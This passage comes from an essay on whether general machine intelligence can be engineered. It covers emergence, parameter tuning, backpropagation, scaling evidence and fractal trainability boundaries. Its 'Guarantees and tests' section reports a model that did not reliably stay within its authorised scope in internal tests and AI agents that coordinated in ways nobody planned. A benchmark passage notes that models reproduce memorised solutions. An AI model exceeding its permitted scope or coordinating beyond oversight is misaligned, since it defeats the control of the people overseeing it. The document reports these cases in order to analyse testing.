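Hillis (1988), in *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden*, doubted that builders could simply wait for intelligence to emerge, but he thought they could get a long way with only a little understanding. For example, physicists could reproduce whirlpools and turbulence with imaginary particles that all have the same mass and speed, move along a hexagonal grid and bounce off one another like billiard balls. Real molecules don't behave this way, but the simulation works because it conserves energy and the number of particles. The physicists knew enough about fluids to choose those features and ignore the rest.

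Hillis had also evolved computer programs that sort numbers. In each generation, programs that sorted quickly and accurately were more likely to survive. The survivors produced offspring by combining their instructions, with occasional random changes. After tens of thousands of generations, a population of hundreds of thousands contained very efficient sorters. Hillis did not understand in detail how they worked, and he said that if the process had failed, he would have had very little idea how to fix it.

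Hillis tried to estimate how large an emergent intelligence would have to be. People seem to memorise less than 100 bits a second, so someone who learned at that rate for 16 hours a day would know less than 50 billion bits by the age of twenty. Allowing for slower learning, he guessed that a machine would need about a billion bits, give or take a factor of 100. GPT-3's 175 billion weights occupy about 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each, though a trained network does not store its knowledge as compactly as Hillis assumed. He was closer about the source of the knowledge, which language models get from human writing. He expected the emergent system to be only a base, to which people would have to add human knowledge, much as they teach a child.

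In 1996 the engineer Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used artificial evolution to design a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. He evolved it on a physical chip whose connections a computer can rearrange. The circuit could use 100 of the chip's cells and had no clock, the regular signal that normally keeps a digital circuit in step. A computer loaded each candidate design onto the chip, played it the tones, and bred new candidates from the best ones.

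After several thousand generations, Thompson had a circuit that worked. Some of its cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them at a fixed value. The evolved circuit relied on physical properties of the silicon that designers normally try to keep from affecting a chip's behaviour. Simulating it as a set of ideal logic gates would have given the wrong answer, however fast the computer, because the simulation would have used the wrong local rules.

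The design also performed worse on a different part of the same chip, and it was reliable only over roughly the range of temperatures in which it had evolved. Thompson had tested only whether it worked in one place under those conditions. He later bred circuits by testing each candidate on several chips at different temperatures, so that a design had to work on all of them to score well. His experiments support Loosemore's claim that people can find working mechanisms through experiment without first deriving them. But a successful test gives little evidence of how a mechanism will perform under untested conditions.

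### Is machine general intelligence mathematically impossible?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith go much further than Loosemore. They claim that nobody will ever build a machine with general intelligence, even at the level of a crow, and they compare such a machine to a perpetual motion machine. They argue that the only way to build one would be to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts what the brain does. The brain is a complex system, and they hold that no such model is possible for complex systems.

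William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) that "cannot" can mean either that people do not currently know how to do something or that no method could ever exist. He accepts that people may not currently know how to model complex systems fully. To show that no method could ever exist, Landgrebe and Smith would need a proof like the one for the halting problem, and they do not give one. They often write only that no "existing" or "known" mathematics is adequate. When they consider future mathematics, they appeal to the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Nobody has identified a law that a generally intelligent machine would break, whereas a perpetual motion machine would break established laws of physics.

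Rapaport also notices that Landgrebe and Smith come close to defining complex systems as those that nobody can model predictively. That definition makes it trivially true that nobody can model complex systems this way, and the difficulty is showing that the brain is such a system. One of the textbooks Landgrebe and Smith cite for their account of complex systems describes these systems as algorithmic and rejects the view that people can never understand them.

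Even if a perfect model of the brain is impossible, engineers may not need one. Rapaport compares the impossibility argument to saying nobody can reach the Moon because no ladder is long enough. Rapaport also distinguishes emulation, which copies how a system produces its results, from simulation, which only has to produce similar results. A self-driving car has to cause fewer serious accidents than human drivers do, which is possible without a mathematical proof that it will never crash. People also act on incomplete models of the world, and often have to leave out most of the detail to act at all.

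Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restated their case that October in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, where they now rely on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one very long history is the same as the average over many parallel histories. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble described by Ole Peters, in which a player's wealth is multiplied each round by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average wealth of many players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 is 1.05. But a win followed by a loss multiplies a player's wealth by 0.9 over two rounds, so a typical player loses about 5% a round.

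Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. A network that does well on its training data will reliably do well on new data only if the new data come from the same distribution. They argue that human behaviour and its environment are non-ergodic and keep changing, so nobody can collect an adequate sample, and good results on past data don't guarantee good results on future data.

The gamble shows that a non-ergodic process can be easy to model. After 100 rounds, a typical player who started with £100 has about 52p, while the average over all possible outcomes is about £13,000. Anyone can work out both figures with a calculator. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example is simple and say that real complex systems are different. If so, they would have to show what, other than non-ergodicity, makes those systems impossible to model.

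Losing a guarantee also doesn't make failure certain. People learn from a limited past too, and Landgrebe and Smith write that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. They are materialists, so they accept that a physical system does this. The brain also developed without anyone modelling it mathematically. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show why no physical system running a program could do the same.

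Landgrebe and Smith come closer to Rapaport when they reply to an argument from physics. The physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. Landgrebe and Smith regard this as an unproven conjecture, and add that nobody could obtain the equations and the starting state for the brain's roughly 10²⁶ particles anyway. They now describe the necessary models as unobtainable in practice, but still claim that no machine will ever have general intelligence. However, Hillis and Thompson obtained working systems without first modelling them, so the practical difficulty of modelling a brain does not show that nobody can build an intelligent system another way.

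Landgrebe and Smith also criticise the benchmarks on which language models appear to do well. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions, presumably because they had seen them in training. Memorised solutions make a model look better than it is, while tests that reject correct programs make it look worse. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad benchmarks cannot prove their thesis, because a model may have an ability that a faulty test fails to establish.

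They make one testable prediction, that benchmarks with fresh, secret material will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is false, since Nanda's small network learned to add pairs of numbers it had never seen. They may instead mean that machines cannot cope with unfamiliar kinds of situation. ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of that, and the steep rise in its scores during 2026 is hard to reconcile with a fixed barrier, even if developers trained their models on similar games.

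### What the success of neural networks changes

Loosemore claimed that AI's disappointing first fifty years were what one should expect if he was right, so later success must count against his view. Neural networks and gradient descent were already decades old in 2005. Since then, developers have used them, with new network designs and vastly more data and computing power, to build systems that can write software, answer expert questions and hold conversations. His pessimism about known methods now looks much too strong.

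Loosemore could reply that these systems show he was right to warn against copying mechanisms from the desired behaviour. The arithmetic in a single unit does not resemble reasoning, and the modular addition network learned circles and frequencies that nobody had built in. Developers also choose structures and hyperparameters largely by trial and error, which supports his call for experiment over derivation.

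However, the experiments differ from the ones Loosemore wanted. He hoped that researchers would start from what psychologists know about people and discover how local mechanisms produce intelligence. Developers mostly measure how well a whole network performs, and often never learn how it achieves that performance. Their search is also guided, because gradient descent directs every change to the weights and developers can use scaling laws to predict roughly what loss a larger network will reach. A designer can therefore make progress with a few reliable regularities, even when most of the system's behaviour remains unpredictable.

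Loosemore's argument gives no reason to expect an obstacle at one level of ability rather than another, and each new ability that developers obtain with the same methods makes the argument less persuasive. The real obstacle could still lie ahead, as someone who doubts that current models have general intelligence might argue.

### Guarantees and tests

Loosemore's doubts about guarantees have held up better. Reuters reported in September 2026 (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, the limits on what it had permission to do, in internal tests. These limits are close to the kind of bound that Wilson wanted designers to guarantee, and OpenAI had built a very capable model without being able to ensure in advance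 that it would respect them.

The case shows that tests can reveal a dangerous flaw before the public gets access to a model, even if nobody can derive that flaw from the weights. Like Thompson's tests, they reveal flaws only under the conditions they cover. The case does not prove that the failure was impossible to foresee, because OpenAI may have expected problems and planned the release assuming it could fix them in time.

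METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that AI agents in a test had coordinated with one another in ways that nobody had planned. Testers who examine one agent at a time will never see coordination, because it happens only in a group. Calling the coordination practically unpredictable would require showing that nobody could have foreseen it with the knowledge and computing power available, for instance by first running a small group of the same agents. If such a trial would have revealed it, the testers' mistake was to examine agents individually for a risk that came from the group.

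## Is setting the parameters the hardest part of building general intelligence?

A parameter is any number that designers or a training process must set before a system works as intended. Tuning means searching for good parameter values while the system's structure stays fixed. If nobody can derive an intelligent system's behaviour from its parts, nobody can derive the right parameter values either, which seems to imply that most of the work of building general intelligence will be tuning.

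According to this argument, nobody can calculate how a system's behaviour depends on its parameters, so designers have to try out values. The parameters interact, so designers can't find the best value of each one separately. And because intelligence is a property of the whole system, every trial means running the whole system, perhaps for weeks. Even a team that had the right design from the beginning would then spend most of its time looking for values that make it work.

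Interactions between settings can mislead someone who tests them one at a time. Suppose a system has two settings, each either low or high. It scores 60% when both are low, 40% when only one is high, and 90% when both are high. Someone who starts with both low and raises each one alone will see the score fall both times and wrongly conclude that the starting values are best.

With more parameters, testing every combination becomes impractical. If a system has 30 parameters with 10 possible values each, and they don't interact, a designer can test each parameter separately, in 300 trials altogether. If they may interact in any way, there are 10³⁰ combinations to consider. A million computers, each testing a million combinations a second, would need about 32 billion years to try them all.

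### Which parameters?

Training routinely sets the billions of weights in a language model, which should be hopeless if even 30 parameters are too many to search.

Hyperparameters fit the argument better, because there are dozens of them and people usually have to choose them by trial and error. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lists about two dozen settings for a single small transformer, including the learning rate, the number of examples in each batch and the ratio of training text to weights, so 30 is a realistic number.

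The claim that most of the work is tuning is more interesting if tuning excludes changes to the architecture, meaning the overall structure of the system. If the architecture counts as another parameter, the claim only means that most of the work is finding a good design, which hardly anyone disputes. The boundary is blurred, though, because some hyperparameters, such as the number of layers, also change the structure.

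### Why the search need not be blind

The arithmetic assumes that each trial shows only whether one combination works, and it leaves out how many combinations are good enough. If one combination in a thousand works, random guessing takes about a thousand trials on average to find one, however many combinations there are. More importantly, when performance changes gradually with the settings, even a bad result can show which way to move them.

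Gradient descent uses this kind of information, namely the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The obvious way to estimate the slopes is to raise each weight slightly in turn, rerun the network, and measure the change in the loss. For GPT-3, that would take 175 billion extra runs per training step.

Backpropagation, the standard method, computes all the slopes in one backward pass from the loss. For example, suppose a network has one input and two weights in a row. The input is 2 and the first weight is 3, so the middle unit outputs 6. The second weight is 0.5, so the network outputs 3. If the right answer is 5 and the loss is the square of the error, the loss is 4.

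The backward pass begins with the slope of the loss with respect to the final output, which is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4. The second weight multiplies 6, so its slope is −4 × 6 = −24. The middle unit affects the output through the second weight, so its slope is −4 × 0.5 = −2. The first weight multiplies the input of 2, so its slope is −2 × 2 = −4. Raising the first weight from 3 to 3.01 lowers the loss by about 0.04, which matches this slope.

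The method saves computation by reusing the middle unit's slope. In a large network, thousands of weights may feed into one unit, and all affect the loss only through that unit. The backward pass works out the unit's slope once, then needs just one more multiplication for each of those weights. If a unit feeds into several others, the method adds up its effects through all of them.

Running the network forward takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes about four, two to carry the slopes back a layer and two to find the slope for the weight itself. Training a network with N weights on D tokens therefore takes roughly 6ND operations. Finding which way to adjust every weight takes only about as much computation as two extra forward runs, whether the network has a thousand weights or a trillion.

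These slopes are accurate only for small changes, so training takes many steps, and it may end at weights that aren't the best possible. Nobody knows how much better the best weights would be, because nobody can check all the combinations. But developers only need weights that work well, and those are much easier to find.

### Tuning hyperparameters

Backpropagation doesn't give a slope for the number of layers, since a network can't add a tenth of a layer. Researchers can still avoid a blind search over hyperparameters by assuming that performance varies with them in a simple way. Suppose they try learning rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 and get losses of 4.3, 4.0 and 4.1. A parabola through those three points, plotted against the logarithm of the learning rate, has its lowest point at an untried value of about 0.018.

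Gundlach and colleagues used this method to choose learning rates. For each kind of network, they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes, using 5% of the normal amount of training text. They fitted a parabola at each size to estimate the best rate, then fitted a formula for how the best rate changes with size. After these 88 short runs for each kind of network, they could calculate a learning rate for any size.

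This method works because the best learning rate changes smoothly with size. The method also tunes only one hyperparameter. The researchers took most of the other settings from earlier studies, so they relied on years of other people's tuning and could have missed a better combination.

### Tuning a chess engine

Chess engines show how hard tuning can be without backpropagation. A modern engine may have more than a hundred numbers that control its search, such as how much to reduce the search depth for an unpromising move. A tiny change in one of these numbers usually leaves the engine's move the same but occasionally changes it completely. There is therefore no useful slope to calculate, and the tuner has to test changes by having the engine play games.

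Programmers often use a method called SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation. It changes all the parameters at once, in random directions, and estimates the slope for parameter i as

gᵢ = [F(θ + cΔ) − F(θ − cΔ)] / (2cΔᵢ)

Here θ is the list of current settings, F is the measured performance, c is the size of the change, and Δ is a list of random +1s and −1s. The method then moves each parameter a small step in the direction of its estimated slope. In chess, the version with settings θ + cΔ can play against the version with θ − cΔ, and the result of the match replaces the difference in the formula.

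SPSA can estimate a direction for every parameter from one comparison because the errors average out over repeated comparisons. Suppose there are two parameters, with true slopes of 3 and 1. If both go up together, the measured slope is 3 + 1 = 4, and SPSA estimates 4 for each. If the first goes up and the second goes down, the measured slope is 3 − 1 = 2, and the estimates are 2 and −2. Both pairs of estimates are wrong, but they average to the true slopes, 3 and 1.

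Each step needs only two trials, or one match, however many parameters there are, but the slope estimates get noisier as parameters are added. With 100 equally important parameters, the combined effect of the other 99 on one parameter's estimate is typically about ten times as large as that parameter's own slope, so the tuner has to average out this error over many steps.

Chance in the games adds more noise. A gain of 2 points on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for chess, raises an engine's expected score from 50% to only about 50.3%. If 60% of games are draws, it takes about 48,000 games for that gain to be twice the typical error in the measured score, but only about 500 for a gain of 20 points. To play fewer games, engine developers use tests that stop as soon as the evidence is clear enough.

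Setting billions of weights in a language model can be easier than setting a hundred search parameters in a chess engine, because the difficulty depends much more on how much information each trial provides than on how many combinations there are. During training, a language model gets a graded score on every token, and backpropagation uses those scores to calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the result. Tuning a chess engine provides only a win, a draw or a loss after a whole game.

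### Could a system tune itself?

Goertzel and Loosemore argued about tuning in AGI mailing list messages quoted by another member, James Ratcliff. Goertzel granted that general intelligences would be complex and that tuning all their parameters from outside was probably intractable, but he thought a well-designed system could tune itself.

Goertzel saw an obvious objection: a component able to tune a complex component would have to be complex too, and would need tuning itself. He answered that a slightly simpler component could tune each one, until the chain reached something simple enough for people to set up. He didn't claim that this works for every complex system, only that somebody could build a general intelligence out of components for which it does. He called his argument conceptual, since he had not defined complexity formally, and pointed out that Loosemore was relying on intuition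 as well.

Neural networks later supported much of Goertzel's idea. Gradient descent takes a few lines of code and has few hyperparameters, but it tunes billions of weights. This shows that a tuner can be much simpler than what it tunes, and that the chain of tuners can be very short. However, gradient descent usually tunes the weights before developers release a model, whereas Goertzel imagined a system that managed its own complexity as it ran.

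An automatic tuner also needs a measure of success. In a December 2007 exchange with Loosemore, Ed Porter, another member of the list, noted that genetic algorithms, which search by imitating evolution, had succeeded where there was a clear measure. He did not know what would happen if a genetic algorithm controlled the high-level behaviour of a general intelligence, for which there would often be no simple measure. Developers of language models avoided much of this problem by using the loss on predicting text. This loss doesn't measure intelligence directly, but it falls as models acquire many useful abilities.

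### Loosemore's reply

Loosemore replied to Goertzel with a hypothetical example about architecture. Designers build a system that attaches a truth value to every statement, such as 0.9 for "I like cats", but the mechanism for keeping these values consistent fails as the system grows. In the example, the only systems that work never store truth values, although an observer can calculate them from groups of connected symbols whose internal numbers have no such meaning. Loosemore asked how tuning could ever turn the first system into the second. If the complex systems problem caused failures of this kind, he wrote, "parameter tuning will never be good enough."

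Ratcliff answered that both systems would still have to update their knowledge when new evidence arrived, and that any way of representing knowledge would need some tuning. He added that nobody had shown that either kind of system would work or fail at the scale of general intelligence. This fairly described the evidence at the time, but it doesn't answer Loosemore's question about how one system could turn into the other.

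Loosemore was right that tuning cannot fix every structure, since a network with too few units may be unable to do a task whatever its weights are. But he only supposed that explicit truth values would fail, and he told Porter that he was not calling the idea bankrupt. He worried that designers who committed to it at the start might rule out every design that works.

Training can also settle questions that designers used to settle by hand. The networks that learned modular addition had the same basic structure, but some learned the Clock algorithm and others the Pizza algorithm. The designers of a language model don't decide whether it will store truth values. A user can get something like a truth value by asking the model how likely a statement is, which is closer to Loosemore's second system than his first. So tuning weights can do some of what Loosemore called redesign, but only within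 the limits of the structure that people chose.

Porter was less worried about choosing wrongly. He expected some design mistakes to require major revisions, but said this was normal for a new kind of software. He wanted people to start building systems to see what worked. Loosemore preferred to keep the overall framework simple and put off detailed decisions as long as possible.

### Can a system improve itself without limit?

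Goertzel's proposal would let a system adjust its own settings, but a system that could also redesign itself might escape Loosemore's objection. J. Storrs Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007) examined whether self-improvement could continue indefinitely. Many AI researchers thought it couldn't, and called the hope that it could the "bootstrap fallacy". Fifty years of attempts had produced programs that improved for a while and then stopped. The best known were AM and Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat designed to discover new concepts and rules.

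Hall also considered a theoretical reason to doubt that any practical learner can be fully general. Every learning system has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrow, and a weak one makes it too slow for sizeable problems.

Hall countered with the example of evolution, which also searches for improvements and builds on what it finds. By the same reasoning, evolution should have stopped at single-celled life. It did not, so there must be some way to keep a search manageable as the thing being built gets more complex. The mathematician John von Neumann had looked for a way past what he called the "complexity barrier" when he studied self-copying machines.

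Hall found the scientific community the most convincing example. Individual scientists have limited time and memory and become fixed in their thinking, but the community keeps learning because different people try different biases until one fits. If engineers could build one machine as capable as a human researcher, they could build a community of them. Hall concluded that unlimited self-improvement is possible but would need many machines as capable as research scientists, so it would happen more slowly than some people feared.

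His examples show that people generalised too quickly from AM and Eurisko, but not that improvement has no limit. Science could have grown for centuries and still be approaching a ceiling. Scientists also depend on experiments, and adding researchers doesn't make a slow experiment finish sooner. In AI, many of the important experiments are training runs, so a community of AI researchers would still need the slow, expensive trials that make tuning hard for people.

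Hall also expected early human-level AI systems to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of AI. Instead, programming became one of the main uses of language models, partly because a computer can check whether a program works, which gives a clear measure of success for tuning the models.

### Architecture, data and computing power

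The tuning argument would be stronger if better settings accounted for most of AI's progress. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019) gave most of the credit to computing power, arguing that over 70 years, general methods that could use more computation had beaten methods that relied on human knowledge. In chess, a program using deep search defeated Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Sutton described a similar pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

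Sutton advised researchers to build in only the methods that let a system discover things for itself, mainly search and learning. By that standard, setting parameters by hand is a mistake when a machine can do it. But his essay is an interpretation of history and doesn't measure how much each factor contributed. His example of vision includes convolution, a structure that detects the same small patterns anywhere in an image. People chose that structure, so the successful general methods still contained some human design.

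One study estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better methods cut the computation needed to train a language model to a given performance by a factor of about 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues later tried to measure how much individual innovations contributed to this gain. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one part with an older version, and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss.

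| Improvement | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each block of layers instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| Using the AdamW method to update the weights instead of plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 times |
| A better way to represent the order of words | 1.44 times |
| A better function inside the units | 1.17 times |
| A better schedule for changing the learning rate | Less than 1.05 times |

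The improvements also interacted. Reversing four changes made since 2017 should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55 if their separate effects multiplied, but the actual reduction was a factor of 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine may perform worse there than in the Model T, which makes the new engine look more important than it was.

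The biggest gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, with the transformer, and this gain grew with scale. The part of the loss that a model can reduce fell as C^(−0.093) for the transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is the amount of computation. A thousand times more computation would therefore cut this part of the loss by 47% for a transformer and 37% for an LSTM. So Sutton's point about computation depends partly on architecture, because some architectures benefit more from added computation.

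Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the computing power of 2023 and estimated a total gain of about 3,360 times since the LSTM. The transformer accounted for a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and data for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the transformer's share was 72%.

Improving the balance between model size and data is purely tuning, because the structure stays the same. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most additional computation on larger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed in 2022 that developers should increase size and data about equally. With 10²³ operations, the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use for the older advice give a model with about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens of text. The Chinchilla formula gives 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens,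 with a predicted loss of about 2.0 instead of 2.1. Reaching the older recipe's loss with the better balance would take about a seventh of the computation.

Later studies found that tuning was also partly to blame for the mistake in the older advice. The original researchers had used small models, left some parameters out of their count, and kept the warm-up period, when the learning rate rises, at a fixed length. Poor tuning in these small experiments led developers to choose the wrong settings for much larger models.

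### How far to trust the shares

These estimates are uncertain. The largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated to compute budgets tens of thousands of times larger. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way, while keeping the curves fixed at the low end of the tested range, gives totals from 485 to 35,860 times. The conclusion that a few large changes dominate held up better than the total.

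Tuning also affects how well an architecture appears to perform. A small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with the dropout settings that an earlier study recommended for LSTMs, and 5.9 without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The researchers acknowledge that undiscovered "golden" hyperparameters could narrow the gap between the LSTM and the transformer. Similarly, researchers long thought plain gradient descent was unsuitable for transformers, until a study found settings that nearly closed the performance gap.

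In recent years, better data may have mattered more than either tuning or architecture. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each combination of seven public model recipes and seven public collections of text from 2019 to 2025, then compared them on fairly easy tests. The best data improved efficiency 12-fold and the best recipe improved it 3.7-fold. A recipe includes both architecture and hyperparameters, so tuning accounted for at most part of the 3.7-fold gain.

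This doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who did not test data and whose period includes the switch to transformers, which had already happened by 2019. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that most software progress may come from better data, and that much of the measured gain may come from a few changes that work better at larger scales. But Patel and Han warn that small models probably benefit more from carefully chosen data than large ones. They also tuned little besides the learning rate, so their figure for recipes is more uncertain than the error bars suggest.

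The study behind the figure of 22,000 estimated that computing power grew by about seven orders of magnitude in roughly a decade, while better methods contributed a little over four. On a logarithmic scale, computing power therefore accounts for about 60% of the total gain.

None of this evidence directly measures how hard it is to set the parameters. A good learning rate may be only a little more efficient than a slightly worse one, but a network with a terrible learning rate won't learn at all. Finding workable settings can also be slow. Gundlach and colleagues note that researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers well, and that other architectures might need similar effort. The evidence counts against the claim that better tuning produced most of the progress, but it doesn't show how much of the researchers' time tuning took.

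### AI systems as tuners

AI systems now do some of this work themselves. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how the company's models speed up AI development, and distinguished engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, from research. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports a test in which each new model is given code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it run 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it run 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

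The test suits automatic improvement very well, because a computer can time the code and the model can try again. The starting code probably also has plenty of room for improvement, since a person can make it four times faster in a day. Developers have already optimised the code for their largest training runs, so a 52-fold speed-up is unlikely there.

Faster code also doesn't improve a network's design, because a program that does the same training in a fiftieth of the time produces a network with the same abilities. Hall similarly distinguished a mind's speed from what it can learn. The speed-up helps indirectly by letting researchers run 52 trials in the time that one used to take. That would hardly help a blind search, since 10³⁰ trials would still take as long as about 2 × 10²⁸ did before. It would help much more in a guided search like the one for learning rates, where 88 runs were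 enough.

Deciding what to try is closer to design, and AI systems have improved at that too, though less. Anthropic took sessions in which a human researcher had made a wrong turn and asked its models what to do next. According to Anthropic's posts, as collected by Pulse Augur, the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's in 22% of cases in 2024 and 64% with Mythos Preview. BeInCrypto gives 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Because Anthropic chose sessions with known mistakes, these figures don't show that the model has better judgement than researchers in general.

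Improving data may be easier to automate than improving architecture. Patel and Han pass on a suggestion from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could find many improvements in data by training models on different collections and comparing the results. A new architecture is harder to judge from small experiments, because its advantage may appear only at scale. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of loss and 29 times at a lower one. If their curves also hold for much smaller networks than they tested, the LSTM would be more efficient below about 10¹³ operations. An AI system that compared the two designs only at that size would reject the transformer, however many trials it ran.

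## How exactly must the parameters be set?

The tuning argument is strong only if good settings are rare and nobody can predict them. If good settings are common, designers will soon find some by guessing. If they are rare but a quick experiment on a small network reveals them, designers can skip most of the search. Researchers have tested both conditions on artificial networks. Biologists have asked similar questions about nervous systems, which also depend on many parameters.

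### When tuning changes the result

Tuning a network can affect its score more than the choice of architecture. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) compared the LSTM, from 1997, with two newer designs that had better published results. An automatic tuner chose the learning rate, weight decay, several kinds of dropout and a few other settings for each design. The table gives their perplexity on a standard collection of text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 60 means that the network's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 60 equally likely words.

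| Network (24 to 28 million parameters) | Best earlier result | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Network designed by automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last place to first and also won on a second collection of text. Some of its improvement may have come from changes to its structure, such as extra connections between layers. But the newer designs had probably looked better mainly because their inventors had tuned them more carefully than anyone had tuned the LSTM.

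Researchers were still making this mistake years later. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) tested new methods of updating a network's weights, whose inventors claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as with AdamW, the standard method. When Wen and colleagues tuned every method carefully, the fastest were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters and only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion.

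Melis and colleagues also measured the size of the region of good settings. For one LSTM, they restricted each hyperparameter to between 15% and 25% of its full range, centred on the best value. The vast majority of settings in this region gave a perplexity within 3.0 of the best, and results got worse quickly outside it. For six hyperparameters, a region covering a fifth of each range makes up (1/5)⁶ of the search space, or one part in 15,625. If no good settings lay elsewhere, random guessing would take about 15,625 trials on average to find one, whereas the tuner took about 1,500.

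Good settings were therefore rare in this case, but quite possible to find. The precision required also depends on what the researchers want. A network whose perplexity is within 3.0 of the best is quite usable, but in a comparison of architectures, an error of that size would be enough to rank the LSTM below the network designed by automated search.

### A jagged boundary

The most striking evidence of sensitivity concerns the boundary between settings that train a network and settings that make the loss grow without limit. This boundary is easy to calculate for a very simple network, such as the one in the earlier gradient descent example, which had a single weight whose correct value was 3. Each step multiplies the weight's distance from 3 by 1 − 8η, where η is the learning rate, so training works for learning rates between 0 and 0.25 and fails above 0.25.

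Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, studied a slightly larger network, with 16 inputs, one layer of 16 units and 272 weights. He gave the two layers of weights separate learning rates, trained the network with a grid of about 17 million pairs of rates, and mapped where training converged and where it diverged. He then zoomed in on the boundary between the two regions about 50 times, doubling the magnification and running a new grid each time. New detail kept appearing across scales spanning more than ten powers of ten. Near the boundary, a tiny increase in a learning rate can make a successful run fail, and another can make it succeed again.

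Fractals often come from repeating a formula. The Mandelbrot set, for example, is the set of values of c for which repeatedly replacing z with z² + c keeps the result within bounds. Gradient descent also repeats one update many times. Sohl-Dickstein found a fractal boundary in all six versions of his experiment, including one with a single training example and one with a different pair of hyperparameters. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) reports that a simple loss function also produces such a boundary if it has ripples strong enough to stop it from curving upward everywhere.

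These experiments used tiny networks, but *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) describes fractal-like boundaries in transformers of the kind that language models use. Sohl-Dickstein also chose by hand where to zoom in. He notes that parts of the boundary are not fractal. For instance, if the first layer's learning rate is very small, only the output layer learns, and its behaviour follows a known formula.

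### A smooth centre

Away from the boundary, the loss can follow a simple pattern. In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) trained 1,024 networks with random hyperparameters for each of three tasks. Near the best settings, the loss rose roughly with the square of the distance from them, plus random noise from the seed. This description fitted 44% of the runs for a small language model, 57% for a fine-tuned text classifier and 34% for an image classifier.

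These percentages are much larger than one part in 15,625, but they measure something different, because a run can fit the description and still fall well short of the best result. The search ranges were also the kind that practitioners typically choose, so earlier experience had probably ruled out many hopeless settings.

The simple shape makes it possible to predict how a random search will progress. If y* is the best possible loss, the probability that one random trial gets a loss of y or lower is proportional to (y − y*)^(γ/2), ignoring noise. Lourie and colleagues call γ the effective number of hyperparameters. Halving the remaining gap to y* takes about twice as many trials if γ is 2 and about eight times as many if γ is 6. The effective number is lower than the number of hyperparameters varied, because some hyperparameters hardly matter. Counting every parameter, as the tuning argument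 does, therefore overstates the difficulty.

A network can have both a jagged boundary and a smooth optimum because they occur at different settings. As the learning rate rises from a very low value, the final loss falls gradually and levels off near the best learning rate. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) describes how training becomes unstable and the loss rises sharply when the learning rate increases further. The fractal detail lies at the edge of this unstable region. A designer who chooses a learning rate slightly below the best one loses a little performance but stays away from the edge.

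The size of the affected area depends on the boundary's fractal dimension, which is 1 for a smooth curve and 2 for one that fills the plane. Sohl-Dickstein found dimensions from 1.17 to 1.98. Suppose we cover a map of the settings with small squares and then halve their width ten times. With a dimension of 1.55, the share of the map in squares that touch the boundary falls to about 4% of what it was. With a dimension of 1.98, it falls only to 87%, so almost every point in that part of the map is close to a sudden change.

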